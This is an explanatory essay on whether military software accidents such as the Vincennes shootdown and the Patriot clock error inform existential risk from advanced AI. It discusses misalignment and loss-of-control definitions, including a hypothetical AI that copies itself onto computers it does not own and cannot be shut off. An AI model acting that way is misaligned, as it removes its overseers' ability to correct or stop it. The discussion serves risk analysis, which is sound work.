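# Military software harms today and existential risk from advanced AI: one kind of risk or two?

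## What the division between near-term harm and existential risk says

Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) often sort them into two groups. The first is harm that existing systems already cause or could soon cause, such as biased hiring, self-driving car crashes and deaths from military machines. The second is the possibility that much more capable AI will one day kill everyone or permanently end human control over the future. Different researchers study each group of risks, and they have sometimes been rude about each other.

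Military software is hard to place in this division. Suppose the crew of an air-defence missile battery leave it in automatic mode, and the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile and shoots it down. (Soldiers call a mistaken attack on one's own or allied forces fratricide.) Now suppose an AI system copies itself onto computers that its developer does not own, and nobody can find a way to shut it off. In both cases a machine did something its owners did not want, and they failed to stop it in time. But the battery does its damage in seconds and its crew can then switch it off, whereas the escaped system may go on acting indefinitely. If the two cases are related, decades of military accident investigations hold evidence about advanced AI, and some safeguards might work against both, but if they are unrelated, that evidence could mislead.

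### How bad, and by what route

Near-term harm is harm that existing systems already cause or could cause soon. With military software, that mostly means deaths and false alarms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss is possible even if everybody survives. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter on AI risks, counts a totalitarian regime that nobody can ever remove as an existential outcome alongside extinction.

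Catastrophic risk lies between near-term harm and existential risk. It is the risk of very large harm, such as a major war, from which humanity could still recover. Grey and Segerie put the threshold at roughly a tenth of the world's population affected, and give the Black Death and the 1918 influenza as historical examples. The upper boundary depends on recovery, whatever the number of dead, so a nuclear war that killed billions would be an existential catastrophe only if the survivors could never rebuild. An army can investigate a friendly-fire incident and change its software, but nobody could apply the lessons of an existential catastrophe.

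The terms "misalignment" and "loss of control" describe how harm comes about, and neither implies a particular amount of harm. An AI system is misaligned when it pursues something other than what its makers or users intended. This can happen because developers specified a poor proxy for their goal, or because the system learned the wrong lesson from its training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence survey published in February 2026, gives a harmless example of the second cause. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

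Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their intentions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term only where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. For this to happen, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability, and a deployment that gives it the opportunity. The unwanted outputs of today's systems fall outside this definition.

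Other definitions are looser. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes cases where people cede control passively, which the safety report treats separately. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, reviewed many such definitions and found no agreement. One definition they cite, from a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, includes an AI system that "operates beyond the scope intended by human designers or operators". The missile battery would arguably meet this definition if its software counted as AI. It would not meet the safety report's definition, because the crew can turn it off. So part of the disagreement about whether the two cases belong together is only about wording.

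Stix and colleagues divide loss of control into three grades instead of giving it a single definition. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as harm can be, such as human extinction. A mistaken shoot-down would presumably be a deviation. The grades come from twelve scenarios in the literature, which they placed on arbitrary scales using economic impact as a proxy. These scales are enough to rank cases roughly, but they give no reason to think that small cases grow into large ones. Stix and colleagues also found that armed forces already use "loss of control" in other senses, including an enemy's seizure of a nuclear weapon and mishaps in air combat, so a general and an AI researcher could use the phrase for different events.

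### Automation, decision support and autonomous weapons

The term "military AI" is also imprecise. Much military software is ordinary automation that performs a task people have fixed in advance and has no part in choosing targets. Navigation software that keeps a drone on its route is one example, and it may even contain modern AI without making the drone an autonomous weapon.

A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or assessments to people who then decide. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces such systems back to the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate hand-built decision trees. A current example is MetaConstellation, from the US company Palantir, which leaves a person to decide whether to act on its output. It merges data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media posts. Image-recognition models then detect and track vehicles,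 buildings and changes in terrain. By Palantir's account, the software can also alert users when conditions they have set are met and answer questions in plain English.

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains in a 2026 position paper that the user therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will strike, or exactly when and where. The definition does not require AI. Lundgren and Wood point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it covers landmines, missile interceptors and the anti-radiation missiles that home in on radar, all of which have existed for decades. The missile battery in automatic mode is therefore an autonomous weapon too, although the ICRC notes that air-defence systems generally run on simple rules.

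Governments can define "autonomous" narrowly. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the word for systems that could understand "higher-level intent and direction", and on that basis declared that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Lundgren and Wood think this definition was designed to serve a political aim. The broad definition also has a drawback, because it puts landmines and AI-guided drone swarms in one class, and people may learn little about the swarms from what goes wrong with landmines.

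The distinction between decision support and autonomous weapons depends on a person really making the decision, and automation bias can weaken it. Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. An operator with a few seconds to check a proposed target can accept it immediately, but needs time to find a reason to reject it. Grey and Segerie, drawing on research into the military use of autonomy, report that people under such pressure tend to accept the machine's suggestions uncritically, so a system designed for human control may in practice operate without it. Automation bias also affects weapons that are already autonomous. The US Defense Department's definition of these weapons includes ones that operators supervise and can override, and a supervisor who trusts the display too much will not use the override.

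Wood and colleagues warn that criticisms of one type of military AI do not always transfer to another. The objection from automation bias, for example, does not apply to landmines, because nobody reviews a landmine's target before it detonates. The same caution applies even more strongly to comparing failures in a missile battery with failures in a general-purpose AI system.

### Four dimensions under two labels

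Alan Turing wrote about the fear that machines might take control in 1951. The contrast between short-term and long-term AI problems became common in the 2010s. In 2014 Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell wrote that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all". The missile battery fits this distinction badly, because it is a present-day machine and everyone knows who is in charge of it, but for a few seconds they were not controlling it. By 2018 Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, was describing two factions, "presentists" and "futurists". Some presentists called long-term worries a distraction from real problems, and some futurists thought long-term problems were far more important than any near-term ones.

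The division still guides advice about priorities. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) recommends that policymakers spend most of their effort on more urgent harms, and adds that work on misalignment in today's systems might provide clues about the more distant existential risk. This advice relies on a judgement that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research at even a technician's level. Progress since then has made that judgement out of date, and "long-term" is an unreliable label for any risk that depends on technology changing this fast.

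Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, give the most careful account of what the labels contain. They looked at how other writers defined the terms and found the definitions inconsistent, sometimes within a single text. One guide to AI policy, by Miles Brundage, defined near-term issues by date, as those society faces today, and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise mainly once AI is much more advanced. Prunkl and Whittlestone separate four dimensions that such definitions run together:

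- capabilities: whether the issue concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- impacts: whether the effects on society come at once or much further into the future;
- certainty: whether people understand the issue fairly well or can only speculate about it;
- extremity: whether to consider effects of every size, or to give priority to the very large ones.

Each is a matter of degree. They are also not fully independent, since looking for the largest possible effects usually means accepting more speculation.

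Treating the four as one has led to misunderstandings. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never assumed it was coming soon. Etzioni had used evidence about timing to dispute a claim about how extreme the risk was. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and how tractable it was to work on the problem now.

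Autonomous weapons are among their standard examples of a "near-term" issue. One such weapon is the loitering munition, an expendable uncrewed aircraft that circles over an area, detects a target and crashes into it. It falls at the near end of the scheme on capabilities, because engineers developed such weapons in the 1980s and early 1990s to attack air defences, and even the versions with modern image recognition use AI that already exists.

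The loitering munition is harder to classify by its impacts. The deaths are immediate, but the weapon's influence could last for decades if states that can send machines in place of soldiers become readier to start wars, as some of the studies behind Grey and Segerie's chapter suggest. It is also hard to classify by certainty, because armies are known to use loitering munitions but nobody knows how large numbers of them on opposing sides would interact. Grey and Segerie compare such an interaction to the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading helped drive some share prices down to a cent within minutes, though no battle has yet tested the analogy. The harm also varies in extremity, from the few people killed by one munition to the millions who could die if an exchange between automated forces drew in nuclear weapons.

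So "near-term" describes the technology correctly but is a poor guide to the other dimensions. Likewise, a very advanced future system might cause only minor harm, such as losing someone's luggage. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two-way split has led researchers to neglect the long-lasting effects of systems that already exist. Their scheme can show that a loitering munition and a runaway AI system might both lead to extreme harm, but two systems can be similar on all four dimensions and still go wrong for unrelated reasons.

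### Sorting by cause

Grey and Segerie classify each risk twice, by how severe it could be and by what causes it. They name three main causes: misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do harm; misalignment; and systemic risk, which emerges from the way AI becomes part of economies and institutions and has no single culprit. They put autonomous weapons under misuse. Accidents don't have their own category, but are listed among the "risk amplifiers", along with competitive races and corporate indifference, which make every other risk more likely or worse.

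The missile battery is hard to classify in this scheme. It should count as misuse because it is an autonomous weapon, but its crew never meant to harm an ally. It also isn't misaligned in Grey and Segerie's sense, in which the AI system knowingly acts against its developers. That leaves the accident category. In severity, it is a local harm, far below catastrophe.

Grey and Segerie's own example of an accident shows how hard it can be to separate accidents from misalignment. While training a version of the language model GPT-2, OpenAI staff accidentally reversed a sign in the reward, the score that tells the model which outputs to produce more of. The training ran while the team slept, and by the time they noticed, the model was writing fluent and maximally offensive text. A coding error as ordinary as any in military software had produced a model that pursued the opposite of what its makers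 intended, which is misalignment on the definition given earlier. Grey and Segerie accept that their categories overlap, and cite a review of more than 1,600 documented AI risks in which many fitted no single category.

Other recent writers divide the risks differently. Stix and colleagues distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions" but treat both as possible triggers of a loss of control, so on their account an ordinary software fault could contribute to the worst outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates misuse from autonomous misalignment and also notes that a system with little autonomy could still assist a harmful user. Writers still disagree about whether the two risks are best seen as separate, continuous, or cause and effect. A classification cannot settle this, because whoever draws one up has already decided which differences count.

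Particular incidents offer a better test, and three questions help in reading them. The first is what failed. It may have been the code, the data, the display, the crew's training or a decision someone made years earlier when buying the system, and accident theorists disagree about where to look first. A misread radar track only weakly resembles misalignment, but the resemblance is stronger when the software did exactly what its specification required and the specification was wrong.

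The harm from military software was limited when a battery ran out of missiles, an officer distrusted a warning, or a second sensor contradicted the first. Some of these limits would also hold against a more capable system, but others work only because the machine cannot get around them.

Some safeguards may apply to both kinds of risk more easily than others. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions its task requires, a rule that could apply to a missile battery as readily as to a software agent. A human veto over each shot may be harder to apply to advanced AI, because it depends on a person having time to look and on the system waiting for their decision.

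## The USS Vincennes in 1988 and three explanations of military software accidents

On 3 July 1988 the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled Airbus flight from Bandar Abbas in southern Iran to Dubai, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, then the most sophisticated air-defence system at sea. Aegis tracks aircraft by radar, combines its data with that of other ships and guides missiles. Its computers recorded the airliner climbing from take-off until the missiles struck, but crew members told their captain that it was descending towards them.

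Aegis served that day as a decision-support system and supplied accurate data, but the people using it reached the wrong conclusion. In the earlier example, the missile battery itself made the identification error. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, in *Machine Failing* (2024), still counts the shootdown as a software accident, because software can meet every technical requirement and yet fail its users. He compares three theories of such accidents. Each identifies a different cause, so each would lead to different precautions for AI weapons.

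### From take-off to missile impact

The United States had been escorting tankers through the Persian Gulf since 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq. That year an Iraqi aircraft attacked the US frigate Stark by mistake, and the Navy then told its captains they need not wait for an attacker to fire first. Shortly before the shootdown, Iran moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft, and US intelligence warned of a possible attack over the 4 July holiday. The fullest record of what followed is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by Rear Admiral William Fogarty. His team compared the crew's testimony with second-by-second data from the ship's tapes.

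That morning Iranian gunboats fired near the ship's helicopter, and the Vincennes pursued them. It had been shelling them for four minutes when Flight 655 took off, 27 minutes late. Aegis detected the airliner almost at once, 47 nautical miles away and flying towards the ship. The radar could not show an aircraft's size, and the crew labelled this one "unknown, assumed enemy".

The crew then misidentified the airliner. Aircraft carry transponders, which answer a radio query with a code. The airliner's transponder sent a civilian code throughout the flight, and Aegis recorded it correctly. But the ship's identification supervisor had a separate query device, whose search area did not follow the aircraft on the screen. The supervisor left it pointing at the airport for about 90 seconds, during which it picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty concluded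 that a military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, and that unusual atmospheric conditions let it reach the ship. The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and an operator added that label to the large screen used by the captain, Will Rogers. According to *The Fog of War* (Cox 2018), a history for the Navy, a sailor checked the airline timetable but missed the flight, partly because the room was dark, the plane was late, and Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones.

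With the aircraft 28 nautical miles away, Rogers told his headquarters that he would fire at 20 miles unless it turned back. Headquarters agreed, but told him to warn the aircraft first. The ship broadcast repeated warnings on the distress frequencies and got no answer, probably because the pilot was busy talking to air traffic control. Meanwhile one of the ship's guns jammed, and the Vincennes turned so sharply to aim another at the gunboats that books and equipment fell around the crew. An officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard.

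Rogers did not fire at 20 miles. At about 15 miles, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who relayed air reports to the senior officers, began to announce that the aircraft was descending. Rogers fired when it was about 10 miles away. The missiles hit it at 13,500 feet, seven minutes and eight seconds after the radar first detected it. When Rogers decided to fire, he had known of a possible threat for only about three minutes and 40 seconds, and he had spent much of that time dealing with the gunboats.

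Some crew members later recalled altitudes that differed from the Aegis data by thousands of feet:

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data (feet) | Altitude a crew member recalled (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 7,800 |

Others remembered the altitude correctly, and some of the wrong figures may date from after the missiles hit. Fogarty's team noticed that the falling aircraft was at 7,800 feet 33 seconds after the hit. But that cannot explain why people heard reports of a descent before Rogers fired.

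### Why the crew thought the airliner was descending

The Aegis displays made the mistake easier. The large screens showed an aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its current altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small console readout, so an operator had to remember earlier readings and compare them to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Range appeared on the same readout and was falling steadily. The Department of Defense investigators thought the coordinator might have confused the two numbers, or read out ranges that his listeners took for altitudes.

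Their main explanation was psychological. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist suggested that, once the coordinator was sure he was watching an F-14, stress led him to unconsciously distort the data to fit an attack. They called this "scenario fulfillment". The explanation is plausible but hard to test, since someone who had misread a number might have given the same testimony.

Captain Rogers offered a different explanation, which Dotterway's master's thesis, *Systematic Analysis of Complex Dynamic Systems* (1992), set out to check. Every aircraft on the ships' shared data network had a four-digit track number. The Vincennes first gave the airliner the number 4474, while a nearby frigate, the Sides, entered the same aircraft as 4131. Aegis automatically matched the two entries, kept 4131 and released 4474 for reuse, without alerting anyone. Another US ship then gave 4474 to a Navy A-6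 attack jet that was descending over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked what 4474 was doing, an operator typed in the old number and, on this account, reported the jet's descent as the airliner's.

The data tapes partly support this. As the airliner approached the 20-mile mark, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, and the entry showed an aircraft at 11,900 feet flying at 448 knots. Two crew members later recalled the supposed F-14 flying at 445 and 450 knots, although the airliner never exceeded 385. Dotterway also plotted eight crew members' recollections of altitude against time and found that they followed a descending line, with a correlation of −0.84. The A-6 reading fitted that line well. But she had first removed the recollections that agreed with the Aegis data, along with a few that matched neither pattern, so the remaining ones were likely to form a descending line.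 The A-6 was also 110 nautical miles away, whereas the eight crew members put their aircraft within 25. The rest of the sequence, including the captain's question, comes from interviews with Rogers, who had an obvious interest in it.

Fogarty's team had concluded that no track numbers were mixed up on the network, but Cox presents the mix-up as established fact. David Evans, in a 1993 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, objected that Rogers had announced his intention to fire before the airliner reached 20 miles, and so before the reused number could have misled him. This shows that the number did not first prompt Rogers to consider firing. But he did not fire at 20 miles, and a false report of a descent could still have helped persuade him to fire a minute later.

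Senior officers disagreed about whether the false descent mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, while General George Crist, who ran US Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Fogarty wrote that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis. But an automatic system might still have shot down the airliner. Aegis could not tell an airliner from a fighter, and Flight 655 was an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was heading for the ship and was not answering warnings. Software instructed to fire on such aircraft would have fired on it.

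Evans put more of the blame on Rogers. He wrote in the U.S. Naval Institute article that the Vincennes had chased the gunboats into Iranian waters, and that they turned towards the ship only after Rogers had permission to fire. If so, Rogers created much of the time pressure that the official inquiry treated as an excuse. He denied entering Iranian waters, but Cox confirms that he did, and that officials initially removed this from the public version of the inquiry. The earliest public account was also wrong about the airliner. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Crowe had said that it was diving, exceeding 500 miles per hour and flying outside its usual air corridor, but Fogarty found otherwise on all three points.

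The captain of the Sides, David Carlson, was 18 miles away and saw nearly the same data. He told Evans that he judged the aircraft no threat because it was slow, climbing and sending out no radar signals. When he heard that Rogers meant to shoot, he began to doubt himself, since Rogers had an Aegis cruiser and an intelligence team. "He must know something I don't know," he remembered thinking, and he did not object. His deference resembles automation bias, although the machine he deferred to was on another ship.

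### Normal accident theory

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in technologies that are both complex and tightly coupled. A technology is complex if its parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee or even follow at the time, and tightly coupled if one event leads to the next so quickly that people have little chance to step in.

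A tightly coupled system needs firm central control, because a small mishap can become a disaster before anyone has time to discuss it. But a complex system needs to give people close to a problem the freedom to improvise, because they are probably the ones who understand it. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both central control and this local freedom. Scott Sagan applied the argument to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). Ding cites the false missile warning of 1979, when training data entered a live warning system, as an accident of this type.

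The theory predicts that minor faults will combine in unexpected ways, even when each component works as its designers intended. Much of the Vincennes case fits. The airliner left late, during a gunfight, while a military transponder was probably answering from the same airport and the atmosphere was carrying signals unusually far. A gun jammed at a critical moment, and a track number may have changed. None of these events would normally have killed anyone, and the crew had less than four minutes to make sense of them.

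But some of these problems were predictable. The query device could be left pointing at the wrong place on any day. Dotterway thought the failure to tell two aircraft apart mattered more than stress, and argued, in passages Ding cites, that operators should have had an alert when a track number changed. Dotterway's thesis supervisor, Nancy Roberts, told Ding that such risks were already well known. The theory is also difficult to test with one case, because investigators can nearly always find an unlucky combination of events after a disaster. It doesn't give a date or a rate that could turn out wrong.

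### High reliability theory

In the 1980s and 1990s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and other researchers studied organisations that seemed to contradict Perrow, such as US nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, which ran dangerous and tightly connected operations with very few accidents. The researchers attributed this to how the crews worked. Crews trained constantly and studied their failures. Commanders made routine decisions, but the most knowledgeable person could take charge in an emergency, whatever their rank. Experienced operators could bypass a procedure if following it would be dangerous. If the researchers are right, accidents should be rare in organisations with these habits and more common elsewhere.

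The Vincennes lacked some of these habits. The officer who coordinated its air defence had not finished qualifying for the post, and the Department of Defense investigators thought the petty officer who reported the descent was making up for a lack of leadership. Rogers had also moved his best air-defence officer to a seat beside him, where the officer had radio duties as well, so nobody experienced was double-checking the reports at their source. The ship had deployed at short notice and missed two exercises that normally preceded a tour in the Gulf. Ding also cites a *Newsweek* investigation, which reported that one tactical officer was uncomfortable with computers and used his screen to hold sticky notes.

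But the Navy had given the ship its highest readiness ratings, and the air-defence officer beside Rogers had served on board for five years. The officer could have seen that the aircraft was climbing by glancing at the readout in front of him, but he passed on the false report because, as he testified, "I had no reason to doubt them." High reliability theory recommends deferring to the people closest to a problem, and on the Vincennes this sort of deference let a mistake reach the captain. A defender of the theory could answer that a petty officer is not necessarily an expert, and that good crews check each other's work. That answer is reasonable, but it makes it easy to decide after an accident that the crew was never highly reliable.

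Another of Ding's reservations is that many of the military operations the theory is based on, such as flying from a carrier outside combat, partly protected safety from competing priorities. Rogers had to weigh the risk of killing civilians against the risk of losing his ship, and waiting for better information increased the risk to the ship.

### Software development lifecycle theory

Normal accident theory and high reliability theory are mostly about what happens once a system is in use. Ding argues that many accidents begin years earlier, when officials write a contract and engineers decide what the software will do. He cites a study of military aviation mishaps that placed 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions at the concept stage.

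The American armed forces have usually bought software by the "waterfall" method. Officials first write down the requirements, then a contractor designs, builds and tests the product, and finally the military receives it. The people who will use it mostly see it near the end. Ding describes three ways in which this produces accidents:

- Engineers who have little contact with users build confusing displays and controls.
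- Nobody discovers how people will actually use the system, so some dangers stay hidden.
- When users do find a problem, the basic design is already too expensive to change.

So the theory predicts that investigators who look back far enough will find a problem that was known or easy to discover, and a development process that kept anyone from fixing it.

The problems with Aegis trace back to RCA, which won the main contract in 1969. Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer in the mid-1970s, had served in Vietnam on ships with earlier systems of the same kind. He wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft was gaining or losing altitude, and remembered screaming at his boss about it, but he lost the argument. Jaffe also told Ding that when RCA sent the Navy its written requirements, the Navy reviewed them in a single meeting of a few hours.

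Later tests were also unrealistic. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that crews in Aegis trials could work out roughly when and from where a test threat would arrive. It published the report three weeks after the shootdown but had finished its interviews in March 1988, so hindsight had little influence on the criticism.

The official inquiry supports Ding's argument, probably more than the investigators intended. The Department of Defense investigators recommended studying ways to show altitude on the large screens and to make the query device follow the selected aircraft. Admiral Crowe suggested showing whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, which is close to what Jaffe had asked for. Yet Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the 153-page report and none to RCA.

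Whether Jaffe's indicator would have saved the airliner is less clear. Jaffe granted that his managers had some good objections: space on the display was limited, more information could overload operators, and the shape of the radar beam made the calculation unreliable. They also said that the Navy had never asked for it. The indicator would have helped only if someone had looked at it, and Rogers had his display set to the gunboats, while his air-defence adviser ignored an altitude reading that was in front of him. The query device is a stronger example of the theory, since a search area that followed the aircraft might have prevented the F-14 report, but neither change would have kept the Vincennes out of Iranian waters.

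### Ding's four cases

Ding tested his theory by process tracing, which means following the chain of events in a case and checking which theory's predictions match the evidence. He first looked for evidence that only his own theory would predict, such as a known fault that came from the development process, did not make the system more complex and could not have been fixed by training. He then asked whether decisions made during development had created the conditions that cause accidents according to the other two theories. His sources included declassified documents and interviews with people who had built or tested the systems.

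He chose three accidents that other writers usually attribute to complex technology or badly trained operators, because they would be hard cases for his own explanation. Besides the Vincennes, he chose the Patriot missile system's attacks on friendly aircraft in 2003 and the collision of the destroyer USS John S. McCain in 2017.

The McCain turned suddenly into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the McCain's commander had put the navigation system into backup mode, which allowed crew at different stations to take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller. The system had touch screens instead of mechanical throttles, and the National Transportation Safety Board found that this design made the crew's errors more likely. The Navy's specialists in designing equipment for people did not take part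 in modernising the system. In a Navy survey after the collision, crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Each theory can explain part of this accident. The sea lane was crowded and the controls were needlessly complicated, as normal accident theory would predict. The crew was exhausted and poorly trained on the system, as high reliability theory would predict. But the commander had got used to backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards, partly because he could not understand some of the automatic functions. Here an officer's freedom to work around the normal procedure made the ship less safe, and poor design was part of his reason for doing so.

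The fourth case was a success. In August 2021 the United States and its allies flew more than 120,000 people out of Kabul in 17 days, and planners assigned arrival and departure times using software from Kessel Run, an Air Force software unit. Its engineers worked in short cycles and had users try each version. When the number of flights overloaded the tool, the engineers repaired it within 12 hours, and liaison officers told them what the planners needed. In an earlier modernisation programme, which the Air Force gave to Lockheed Martin in 2006, developers still had little contact with users a decade after officials set the requirements.

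This is encouraging but limited evidence. Kabul was a single short operation, and a scheduling error there might have forced an aircraft to land without refuelling somewhere that would not accept its passengers, but it would not have fired a missile. All four cases are American, because Ding had better access to people and archives in the United States. He also acknowledges that each accident had several causes. And since the waterfall method was normal for US military software, it must also have produced many systems that never killed anyone by accident, so four cases cannot show how much more dangerous it is than the alternatives.

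Ding thinks that poor development can make a system complex and tightly coupled, and can prevent a capable crew from making it safe, and he does not claim to have refuted the other theories. His view makes the three accounts easier to reconcile, but it also gives lifecycle theory a partly built-in advantage, because almost any feature of a machine can be traced to a decision by its designers. The Vincennes evidence is most persuasive where it shows a specific defect that a specific change could have removed.

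### What each theory implies for AI weapons

If normal accident theory is right, better training and clearer screens may make accidents with AI weapons rarer but will not eliminate them. Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher whom Ding cites, expected such accidents to be "particularly acute in military AI applications". Armed forces would then have to limit the damage one accident could do, for instance by giving each weapon little ammunition and a small operating area, building in delays, and keeping it away from nuclear forces. Delays are risky because a ship that waits too long may lose its chance to stop a real missile. Limits on ammunition and area work even if no one knows in advance why a weapon will fail, so they could also help against a misaligned system, provided it could not get around them.

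High reliability theory gives more reason for optimism. Researchers have proposed it as a model for managing autonomous weapons, and following it would mean spending money on experienced operators, honest reporting of near misses and the authority to stop an attack. But while a skilled operator of an autonomous weapon can choose when to activate it, and perhaps when to call it back, they can no longer question an identification at the last moment. Practice with familiar failures also might not prepare a crew for an unfamiliar one in a learned model.

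If Ding is right, safety work has to start with the contract. Soldiers would try early versions while the design could still change, and developers would keep revising the software after delivery. He expects established contractors to resist, and notes that the Defense Department has praised this approach more than it has used it. He also doubts that continuous revision suits nuclear command and control. The same doubt applies to highly capable AI, because lifecycle theory and high reliability theory both rely heavily on people learning from failures they can still correct.

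## The Patriot missile system in 1991 and 2003

The US Army's Patriot air-defence system failed in opposite ways in two wars against Iraq. On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, did not fire at an incoming Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. In March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen. Another American pilot fired on a battery that had locked its radar on to his plane.

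A Patriot battery consists of a radar, a control station for the crew and eight launchers. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only after an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which makes it a real version of the missile battery in the earlier example.

### The clock error at Dhahran

Engineers designed Patriot for use in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about twice the speed of sound. They expected a battery to move every few hours to avoid detection. In 1991 the Army used it against Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew at about five times the speed of sound, and left batteries in fixed positions. The battery guarding Dhahran's air base had been running for more than 100 hours when the Scud arrived. The attack also wounded 97 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*.

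Congress asked the General Accounting Office (GAO) to find out why the battery had not fired. GAO investigators read the program's code, and their report, *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), confirmed the Army's finding that the fault lay in how the computer handled time.

When the radar first detects something that could be a Scud, the computer uses the object's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It then processes only the echoes from the range gate, a small region around that predicted point. If an object appears inside the gate, the computer treats it as a confirmed Scud. If the gate is in the wrong place, the computer throws away the missile's echoes.

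Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, and the program multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. But one tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form. In binary it is 0.000110011001100…, with the pattern 0011 recurring for ever. The computer's registers, which hold numbers during a calculation, were only 24 bits long, so it kept the first 23 digits after the point and dropped the rest. The dropped digits are worth 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000095 seconds per tick of the clock. A hundred hours is 3.6 million ticks, so the error had grown to

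3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ ≈ 0.34 seconds.

Truncation error alone does not explain the failure. In *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile* (1992), the computer scientist Robert Skeel pointed out that tracking depends on the time between two radar pulses, so an error that affects both times equally should almost cancel. Over an interval of one second, about a millionth of a second of error would remain, during which a Scud moves less than two millimetres. Skeel explained that programmers had added a more accurate way of converting the clock time while adapting the software to ballistic missiles, but had not inserted it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The program was therefore subtracting a truncated time from an accurate one, and the full 0.34 seconds of error remained.

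Published figures for the distance between the gate and the Scud differ because they are based on different Scud speeds. GAO's main text gives a speed of 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,676 metres per second, which puts the gate 576 metres off. Its appendix gives a distance of 687 metres, which implies a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. Skeel wrote only that the distance was more than half a kilometre.

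| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift at about 2,000 m/s (metres) | Shift at 1,676 m/s (metres) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 46 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 115 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 | 276 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 576 |

The outcome is the same whichever speed is used. Army officials told GAO that the system could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which took about 20 hours. After 100 hours, the gate had shifted five times as far.

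Orr (1991), in *Patriot info*, an online summary of an *Aviation Week* article, had earlier reported that this Scud flew faster than usual and exceeded limits in the software. GAO's account is better supported because its investigators checked the code, though a faster Scud would also have been further from the gate. Orr also reported that the system never displayed the missile, even though the crew had received a warning by voice and data. If so, they knew a Scud was coming but had no target on the screen to fire at.

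### Why the correction came a day late

The Army had known about the drift for two weeks. Israeli crews attached data recorders to their Patriots, but American commanders did not, because they feared that a recorder might shut the system down. On 11 February the Patriot Project Office in Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours. Since the shift grows steadily with time, simple multiplication gives 50 percent after 20 hours, but according to GAO, officials did not use the data to calculate when the system would fail.

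Army officials corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February. On 21 February they also warned users that "very long run times" could throw off the targeting, but did not say how long that was. They assumed nobody would run a battery long enough to lose a target. The new software had to travel by air and road in wartime and reached Dhahran on 26 February, a day after the attack.

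But the crew did not need new software. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so a warning to restart at least every 20 hours would have been enough. Ding cites Dhahran in support of his lifecycle theory because the specialists understood the fault but not how soldiers were using the system. The vague warning fits that explanation better than the slow delivery of the new software does.

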